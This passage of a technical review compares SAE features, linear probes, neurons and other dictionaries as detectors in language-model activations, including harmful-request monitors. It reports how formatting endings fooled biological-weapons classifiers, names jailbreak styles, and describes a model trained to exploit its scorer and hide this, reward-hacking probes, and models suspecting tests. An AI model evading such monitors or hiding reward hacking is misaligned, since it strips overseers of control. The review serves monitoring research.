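When positive examples are scarce, adding many negatives can be a simpler way to improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe, some on SAE features, with only 1 to 10 positive examples, as might happen if a model misbehaved very rarely. They then added negatives, which are easy to collect. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for detecting spam. Using 340 negatives raised it by 0.055 for detecting whether a model is being dishonest. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007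 for dishonesty.

Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of the question. This was the most effective method when there were few labelled examples. Like the SAE, the question narrows down what the probe has to learn, but it does this by naming the concept. Unlike an SAE probe, this method requires an extra run of the model on every text.

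### A case where SAE probes did better

The clearest result in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. The interpretability company Goodfire developed it with the Japanese internet company Rakuten and described it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The team trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted classifiers to individual tokens. For privacy reasons, they trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages, but tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

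The SAE probes detected more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations or attention probes, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. They also generally did better when the team deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal information in the training data. A shift in the data and mislabelled training examples are two of the conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for SAE probes.

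Pooling can't explain this result, since every classifier classified one token at a time. The choice of classifier may explain part of it. The SAE probe used a random forest and the raw probe used XGBoost. Both are built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. This suits SAE features better than raw coordinates, because a single feature may well correspond to "part of an address". But Goodfire also tried logistic regression on the raw activations and reports that XGBoost did better.

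The team suggests three other reasons. The move from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than those in earlier tests. Their dictionary has only eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so it may split each concept into fewer features. Much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. On English text like the training data, the raw probes did better. A small model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe at finding each item's exact boundaries and beat it at finding at least half of each item. So the SAE's bias can help, but the evidence comes from one task and from a company that develops and sells interpretability tools.

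Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a possible sign of the same effect when they had a language model write extra spam emails from a few real ones. Probes based on distance to the class averages got much worse as the number of synthetic emails grew, while SAE probes kept improving even with 20 times as many examples. One explanation is that synthetic texts repeat the same stylistic quirks, which shift the averages but may not affect the most relevant features. On the 113 datasets, however, SAE probes were often worse under distribution shift, and Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes reduced performance in two of four tests on new languages and formats.

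### Wrong labels and shortcuts in the data

An SAE probe can be useful for reasons other than its score. Its features come with labels and example passages, so researchers can look up what the probe relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in their own datasets this way, then checked whether they could have found the same errors without an SAE.

The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature from the dictionary with 1 million features had an AUROC of 0.76 on it and seemed to respond to bad grammar. Some sentences that activated the feature were labelled grammatical but clearly weren't, such as "He will can go". When three language models labelled 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority label differed from the dataset's on 25% of them. However, logistic regression on raw activations also picked out mislabelled sentences, and its list of confident disagreements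 with the dataset shared an example with the feature's list.

The feature still agreed with the majority verdict on the mislabelled sentences more often than the SAE probe with k = 128, and much more often than logistic regression. But the three were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the feature must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled ones. For example, if 25% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is right on 75% of all sentences and 60% of the mislabelled ones is right on only 80% of the rest. The feature hadn't learned the dataset's errors because it wasn't trained on the dataset's labels. This makes it useful for finding errors, even if its overall accuracy is no better.

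The second case was a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The team then noticed that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts often ended with a space. The baseline could again have revealed this, because when the team ran the logistic regression over millions of tokens of other text, nearly all of its highest scores were on punctuation.

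Some of the 113 datasets have similar shortcuts. A single feature that seems to track text length scores about 0.99 on each of three datasets meant to test the topic of a news story. High scores on these datasets, for any method, are therefore weak evidence that a model represents the topic. A label can also wrongly suggest that a feature is unrelated to a concept. A feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" had an AUROC of 0.989 for places in Italy.

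Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAEs make this kind of inspection more convenient, since the labels and the tools for browsing them already exist. They also think SAE probes may have an advantage in principle, because a linear probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE probe splits it into parts that researchers can examine separately. They didn't measure how much that helps.

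### Concepts that nobody has named

Every test so far starts with a concept that someone has named. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are poorly suited to this use. Detection and steering take a concept as input, as when a classifier checks whether a text mentions dogs. Other tasks have to produce the concept as output, such as finding what headlines that get many clicks have in common. A probe for "mentions dogs" can help with that kind of task only if someone has already thought of dogs.

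An SAE can help by providing a long list of candidate features. A researcher can compute every feature's value on a set of headlines, find the features that best predict the number of clicks, and look up what they respond to. K-sparse probing starts in much the same way, but selects features that predict a concept rather than clicks. A linear probe trained on clicks might predict them better, but the researcher would then have to work out what its single direction means. Peng and colleagues give examples of features found in such data, including protests and "how to" questions in headlines, and criticism of inaction in speeches to the US Congress. They also cite work that used features to find which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

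This distinction fits the results well and explains why some researchers can lose interest in SAEs as detectors, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in 2025, while others report discoveries with them. But the argument shows only that the usual baselines can't make such discoveries, not that SAEs are better at it than other methods that can. A concept without a feature will also never appear on the list, and a feature with a wrong label may mislead the researcher. Even when an SAE feature leads to a discovery, it may not be the best detector for that concept, because once researchers can name the concept, they can collect examples and train a probe.

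A rival method appeared in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. The work comes from Anthropic, and one of its lead authors also led the study of 113 datasets. Two copies of a language model take the place of the encoder and decoder. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it, up to a few hundred words long. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

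loss = ‖h − (activation rebuilt from the description)‖²

SAEs are also trained to reconstruct activations, but a text description isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features and needs no separate labelling step. The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the team first trains both copies of the model on summaries of the text that produced the activation, and adds a penalty that keeps the writing close to normal language. The trained text-based autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

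The team compared the method with SAEs on a problem where the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the underlying motive. With access to the written descriptions, the agent could find it even without searching the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably raise the agent's success rate in any set-up. The SAEs had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system.

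This is a fair example of an SAE missing an unnamed concept, but the natural language autoencoder had an advantage. It began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained knowledge of the flaws. Both methods were trained on generic text, without the documents that had taught the model about those flaws. An earlier audit had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on a later layer described particular habits but not the motive behind them.

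Unlike an SAE's feature values, written descriptions can also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and checking those by other means.

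A description can also serve as a detector if a second language model checks it for a concept. The team did this to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any token's description mentioned a test, which is maximum pooling with a yes/no score. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them about designing tests. On a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search for open statements of suspicion did, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion. Nobody can observe what the model suspected, so there are no true labels for calculating an AUROC.

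## Detecting harmful text unlike the training data

People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful, but developers have few real examples of someone asking for help with a biological weapon. They therefore train monitors on requests that a language model or a research team made up. Real users phrase things differently, write in other languages, or add a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A high score on test texts that resemble the training texts is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work in use.

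An SAE feature might have an advantage here because the SAE learned it from general text rather than a narrow labelled set. Suppose two numbers in the activations matter, where the first is 1 if the user intends harm and the second is 1 if the request is a question. In the training data, every harmful request is an instruction, (1, 0), and every harmless one is a question, (0, 1). DiffMean and a linear probe both give the direction (1, −1). In use, the monitor receives harmful questions, (1, 1), and harmless instructions, (0, 0).

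| Detector | AUROC in training | Score of a harmful question | Score of a harmless instruction | AUROC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean or probe, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature for harmful intent, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature for questions, sign reversed, (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The intent feature separates the new texts perfectly, while the probe no longer separates the classes. The question feature ranks every new pair in the wrong order, but both features separate the training texts perfectly, so the experimenter cannot use the training labels to choose between them. An SAE therefore helps only if it has a feature for intent and the experimenter can recognise that feature in some other way, such as from an accurate feature label.

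### Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported early, somewhat encouraging results for SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Their preliminary experiments tested how well classifiers could tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic prompts, using either SAE features or raw activations from the middle layer. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the SAE had a million features. They included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data so that the SAEs would learn better biology features.

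With maximum pooling, the feature classifiers did about as well as the raw ones, or slightly better, on synthetic test sets. On a set called "human", the classifier using Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better. The SAE's largest advantage was on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or into encodings such as base64, which writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw one. Biology made up 90% of the SAE's training mix for this result. The team also gives the example of a biology student's question about recovering from pneumonia. Rewriting the question in text-message spelling changed the raw classifier's label, while the feature classifier still labeled it harmless.

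The features also exposed a weakness in both classifiers. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers. In the synthetic data, most prompts with such instructions were harmless. The team wrote three endings that activated the feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless.

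The classifier on raw activations had evidently learned the same accidental pattern, but the pattern was harder to find from its weights. When the team looked for an attack using the raw coordinates with the largest weights, they got endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which caused the classifiers to err far less often. In this case the SAE features were more useful for diagnosing the classifier than for making it robust.

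Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the raw activations. The researchers suspect shrinkage is responsible, since an SAE that underestimates every active feature leaves a scaled-down copy of each in the residual. Where a classifier on the features alone did worse than one on raw activations, adding the residual classifier's predictions made up the difference.

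### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a negative result from a larger test. They had picked the task because they expected SAEs to do well at it. A classifier restricted to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe that can weight every number in the activation.

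The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. The team built one collection of prompts for training and ordinary testing, and a different one for testing under distribution shift:

| | Training distribution | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
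| Jailbreaks on harmful prompts | AIM, a role-play prompt, an adversarial suffix, a "cocky genius" persona | Evil Confidant, a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Instructions that make a harmful text innocuous | Count its words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The last kind of instruction produces good hard negatives. For example, a prompt with "How many words are in the following text" followed by a request for a bomb recipe contains all the alarming words, but the correct response is a harmless word count. The team also put weaker jailbreaks in the training data where they could, to make the shifted test harder.

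All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both training and validation prompts, and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. The best single SAE feature did not fit the training set. With k-sparse probing, classifiers using five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training data and classify similar prompts nearly perfectly. On the shifted prompts, however, these classifiers' performance dropped more than the linear probe's, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

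### Chat data and lost information

The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations, but on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues wondered whether the SAEs therefore lacked features specific to conversation, so they trained them further on real chat transcripts. This clearly improved the best single feature, which came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall the extra training closed only about half the gap.

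New SAEs trained entirely on chat data were no better than the old ones with extra training. Resetting some features to give the SAE room for new concepts had no significant effect, and neither did adding the harmful-intent prompts to its training data. The team recommends the option that takes the least compute, which is to give an SAE trained on pretraining text some additional training on chat data. They caution that their set-up may be too noisy to detect small differences between these variations.

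To separate the effect of using few features from the effect of the SAE itself, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept. Its loss of performance compared with a probe on x was:

| SAE | Training | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
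| With further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Losing the information that the SAE discarded barely affected detection on familiar prompts, but with the original SAE it hurt detection over 20 times as much on the shifted ones. The toy example above suggests how this can happen. If an SAE dropped the number for harmful intent, the number for questions would still separate the training texts perfectly, and the loss would show only on harmful questions. An SAE's performance on ordinary test data can therefore be a poor check on whether it has kept the information a monitor needs.

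Lost information probably isn't the only reason the k-sparse classifiers perform poorly. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE might not capture it with a few features. Intent also depends on what the labellers consider harmful, although the linear probe's success makes vague labels a less likely explanation. Accidental patterns may also have features as clean as those for real ones, in which case limiting the number of features wouldn't favour the real ones.

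The team saw SAE features respond cleanly to accidental patterns in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. Another accidental difference was that some prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The probe's score of 0.999 therefore comes from data that SAE features had helped the team clean. The team might also have found the problems without an SAE, as Kantamneni and colleagues did on other datasets.

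### Why the two answers differ

Anthropic's SAE features sometimes beat raw activations and DeepMind's didn't, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. DeepMind's probe left almost no room for improvement, while Anthropic's raw classifier scored only 0.90 on the translated prompts. Anthropic's feature classifier could use any number of features, while DeepMind's k-sparse classifiers could use at most 50. Anthropic also trained its SAEs on a lot of text about the subject of the test.

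Pooling probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic's features beat raw activations on the synthetic sets only when pooled by taking each feature's maximum over the prompt. DeepMind found that pooling worked only slightly better than using just the token that closes the user's turn, perhaps because Gemma's activations at that token already contain information about the whole request.

Results also depend on the kind of shift. A feature that responds to a concept in many languages should do well on translated prompts. New jailbreaks and new sources of prompts, unlike translation, test whether the classifier has confused harm with something else that was common in the harmful examples. Even on translation the evidence is mixed, since the "living room" feature failed on French. In the study of 113 datasets, SAE probes often did worse under shift than probes on raw activations.

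Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's study, raw activations did slightly better than features on the "human" set, and the team called them a strong baseline that may be preferable where performance matters most.

### What DeepMind's team decided

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening" but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also gave weight to other negative findings from around the same time, including AxBench, the study of 113 datasets, work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research's attempt to detect deception, in which linear probes beat SAE probes. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should be easier to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat simple methods.

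The team decided to give less priority to research on improving SAEs and to explore other topics, such as how training changes a model and how to interpret models built to deceive. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour, and were open to resuming the research if someone made progress on the main flaws. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team described a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems directly relevant to safety. Google DeepMind nevertheless released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that year.

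The decision depends partly on what counts as success. The harmful-intent test is good evidence that a developer with 4,000 varied, labelled prompts should train a linear probe, but weaker evidence about what a developer with ten examples or none should do.

### Probes can fail on new prompts too

A more recent experiment suggests that DeepMind's near-perfect probe may be less typical than it seemed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests harmfulness probes on four model families. The researchers trained the probes on XSTest, in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, then applied them to OR-Bench, which other people wrote by a different method.

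| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations, range over four families | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |
| Best classifier using only the text | 0.728 | 0.640 |

Both kinds of detector did worse on the new prompts, and the probes' scores fell more. For one family, the probe scored only 0.03 higher than the text classifier, and their uncertainty intervals overlapped. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's "hard" prompts, which sound harmful but aren't. On distilled versions of the models, which had trained on another model's outputs, the same probes flagged 38–68%.

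DeepMind's shifted test also included prompts that merely sound toxic. An easier mix of prompts could hide some failures on these, but not many. If a tenth of the harmless prompts had been hard enough to give an AUROC of 0.75, and the probe had ranked all the others perfectly, its total would have been 0.975, well below 0.999. A more likely explanation is that DeepMind's training data was more varied, with several jailbreaks and several ways of making an alarming text innocuous. The models and layers also differ. One good result under distribution shift doesn't guarantee another, so a developer has to test a probe on the kinds of prompts it will receive.

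### Neurons as detectors without labelled examples

A developer with no labelled examples can't train a probe. They could use an SAE feature chosen by its label, but someone has to train the SAE first. Individual neurons need no extra training because they are already part of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested in November whether neurons can serve as "zero-shot" detectors, which need no labelled examples. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, using open-weight models.

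These neurons belong to the feed-forward part of each layer. In many recent models, a neuron receives an input vector x and computes

a = SiLU(x·g) × (x·u), where SiLU(t) = t × sigmoid(t)

The layer then adds a·w to the residual stream. The model learns the vectors g, u and w during normal training, and w stays the same for every text. The first factor is a gate. If x·g is 3 and x·u is 2, the neuron's activation is about 5.7. If x·g is −3 and x·u is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.3. When the gate is open, a negative x·u gives a strongly negative activation, so one neuron can respond to different things with positive and negative activations.

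Shone and Dunlap use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatically written description, and a readout of what the neuron adds to the model's output. The readout comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages Jacobians over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector would change if each number in an earlier one changed slightly. The average gives one linear map per layer, which researchers can apply to a neuron's vector w to find the words the neuron promotes.

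The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives an example of why the readout helps. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

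This neuron would be a poor detector, though, because a monitor that used it to find hacking tools would also flag passages about the Bible. The companion study found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That isn't enough for detection, because a neuron that adds only one concept at a time can still respond to unrelated texts.

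The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them a reasonable starting point for a harm that nobody has collected examples of. Prompting is an alternative in that case, since it also needs no labelled examples.

We can't tell from the ordering whether a neuron detects better than an SAE feature chosen in the same way. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues considered neurons the next best alternative to SAE features for finding accidental patterns in labelled text, but less specific and harder to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. That result concerns how many units an explanation needs, not how reliably one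 unit detects a concept.

Researchers also disagree about how interpretable neurons are in general. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most are understandable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of neurons can distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

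### What developers use in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs for production-ready activation probes. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's papers, the two architectures are very similar. The probes are small classifiers trained on the monitored model's hidden states, not on SAE features. Combining them with a larger classifier reduces both errors and running costs. Smith and colleagues had suggested a similar approach when they found how well a linear probe could detect harmful intent.

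Anthropic's monitoring still targets biological weapons, the subject of its 2024 experiment. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) mentions bug bounties for its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, with rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguard. This confirms that Anthropic uses such classifiers, but doesn't confirm that they read activations.

Interest in reading activations is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models into interpretable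 components towards more immediate safety work.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used a simple supervised direction to look for signs that a model was exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers computed the direction as a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, then checked it by finding the internet texts that activated it most. One of these texts described computer makers designing machines to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads only the written reasoning. This is encouraging evidence for transfer from a narrow training set, though it comes from a company that sells interpretability tools.

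Unsupervised methods have a larger role in audits than in continuous monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. At least one production detector, Rakuten's, uses SAE features, but it filters for personal information rather than harmful intent.

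## Other dictionaries and random controls

An SAE is one way to build a dictionary of directions without labels. Principal components, clusters, stored activations and random vectors also provide directions to search for a concept. If SAE training finds a model's concepts, SAE features should detect concepts better than any of these alternatives, and much better than random vectors. On AxBench, however, Rumbelow's clustering dictionary scored higher than the best features in Gemma Scope.

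### One feature at a time

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven SAE designs under matched conditions in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active per token. One of SAEBench's eight tests, k-sparse probing, mostly uses k = 1, which measures how well the single best feature detects a concept.

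The test has 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets. The tasks cover a person's profession in a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of some code, and the topic of a news story. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over the first 128 tokens of a text, chose the best feature on 4,000 training texts, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. Averaging gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum.

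The score is accuracy, not AUROC, but the two are close for sparse features on evenly split data. If a feature is either on or off, both equal (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2. The precise feature in the earlier worked example scores 0.69 on both.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best single coordinate of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65, and Karvonen and colleagues report that every SAE did significantly better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features at that layer. It scored 0.722 with one feature and 0.852 with five. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the same SAE scored 0.763 with one feature and 0.800 with five, so the gain from the extra features depends a good deal on the tasks.

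Karvonen and colleagues also compared the SAEs with the activations' principal components, and the SAEs' advantage grew substantially as k rose from one to five. A probe on the whole activation is a harder standard, and it reached 94% in a separate experiment on Pythia-1B.

### Which design detects best

The seven designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The table orders them by how well they reconstruct activations when fewer than 100 features are active per token.

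| Design | How it keeps most features at zero |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest values for each token |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but with nested dictionaries |
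| P-annealing | Starts with a penalty on the sum of values and moves towards one that counts active features |
| ReLU | Penalises the sum of the values |

The SAEs rank differently for detection. Among SAEs with 40 to 200 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs did best at single-feature probing, though they are fifth in the table. ReLU SAEs are last in the table, but those with about 65,000 features and more than 200 active per token had the best single-feature scores overall. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor basis for choosing an SAE to detect concepts.

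However, Karvonen and colleagues found that probing accuracy varied little with design, width or sparsity. The layer may matter more, since Gemma Scope SAEs scored higher at later layers. Results on SAEBench also may not carry over to other datasets, since those for the *Shaped SAEs* design did not carry over to the 113 datasets.

### Matryoshka SAEs and absorption

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in order and requires the early ones to work without the rest. Training sets several cut-off points, say 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 features, and adds up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

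loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. General features tend to end up near the front because they reduce the error on more texts.

This penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, the activation for "lion" is a + b, where a is the direction for words beginning with L and b is the direction for lions. Suppose the L feature comes before a cut-off and the lion feature comes after it. Without absorption, the L feature contributes a, which leaves a squared error of ‖b‖² = 1 at that cut-off. With absorption, the L feature is inactive on "lion", so the error is ‖a + b‖² = 2. Absorption still lowers the sum of the feature values from 2 to 1, which reduces the sparsity penalty by λ. Full absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so for any positive λ.

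A little absorption remains. If the L feature's value on "lion" falls from 1 to 1 − t and the lion feature makes up the difference, the error at the cut-off rises by t² and the penalty falls by λt. Ignoring shrinkage, the total loss is lowest at t = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the L feature keeps 90% of its value on "lion", which is plenty for detecting the concept.

The measurements on Gemma 2 2B fit this account. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the nested structure prevents general features from breaking up into narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs improve much less at detecting concepts in whole texts than they do on absorption, probably because a feature has many chances to activate in a text.

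### Telling similar concepts apart

A feature for medicine could detect biographies of dentists fairly well, but it would also be active on biographies of surgeons. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), another SAEBench test, measures whether a dictionary has separate features for similar concepts. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of five professions, find the features that contribute most to one of the probes, and set them to zero. The score is

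TPP = drop in that probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

Suppose removing the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.65 and the other four probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average. The score is then 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the features responded to biographies in general, all five probes would lose about the same amount of accuracy and the score would be near zero.

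TPP has failed several checks, although the idea behind it is sensible. Chanin found that when the test removes 50 or more features, scores fall as an SAE trains, so an almost untrained SAE scores higher than a fully trained one. On artificial activations with known features, the score from removing ten features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends not using the test at all. A TPP score is therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE confuses similar concepts.

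### Dictionaries made of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without training a network. Its entries are activations that the language model has actually produced:

1. Start with a few common activations, each scaled to length one.
2. For each new activation, find the entry with the largest dot product, positive or negative, and subtract that entry's contribution.
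3. Repeat step 2 on what remains until the allowed number of entries is used up. This search is called matching pursuit.
4. If the squared error is still above a threshold, scale the new activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation is (2, 2). Its dot products with the entries are 2 and 2.8, so the search picks the second entry and subtracts 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.32, −0.24). It then subtracts 0.32 × (1, 0), leaving (0, −0.24) and a squared error of 0.058. The new activation joins the dictionary if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.1. A lower threshold therefore gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors.

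Each entry is labeled with the token it came from and the surrounding text. In a dictionary of 17,939 entries for Llama 3.1 70B, the entry from the word "surprising" responds to expressions of surprise. But these labels can also mislead. Another entry came from the word "a" but responds to offers of help with homework, the subject of the surrounding passage.

A stored activation contains everything the model represents at that token, which may make it an imprecise detector of any one concept. In Rumbelow's AxBench test, the single activation that started a region was a much worse detector than the region's average. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one token.

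Leask and colleagues ran SAEBench's probing test on their ITDA dictionaries but advise strong caution about the results, because the test ranks features by the size of their values, and ITDA values can be negative and are on a different scale. They conclude that ITDA does worse than recent designs such as TopK on reconstruction and interpretability tasks, and often about as well as ReLU SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were substantially worse than those of the available SAEs. ITDA's main advantage is that it needs only about 1% of the training data that SAEs need.

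### K-SVD and its descendants

Researchers in signal processing had algorithms for the same problem long before SAEs. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse combination of entries for each activation, for example by matching pursuit. It then improves each entry in turn by taking the activations that use it, subtracting what the other entries contribute, and turning the entry towards the direction that best fits the remainder.

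For example, suppose an entry points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and two activations use it. Subtracting the other entries' contributions from these activations leaves (2, 0) and (3, 0). Both lie along (1, 0), so K-SVD changes the entry to (1, 0) and its values to 2 and 3. An SAE would also move towards this answer, but in small steps, and its encoder must learn to compute the values in a single pass.

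*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies a modern version of this alternation to vision and language models, replacing the encoder with sparse coding for each activation. On artificial data, this method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some in which the SAEs failed. But the method is mainly meant to make results more consistent across training runs, and recovering the dictionary better doesn't necessarily make detection much better. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, searching for the best combination of dictionary elements for each activation barely improved on the best SAE features.

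### Features against single coordinates

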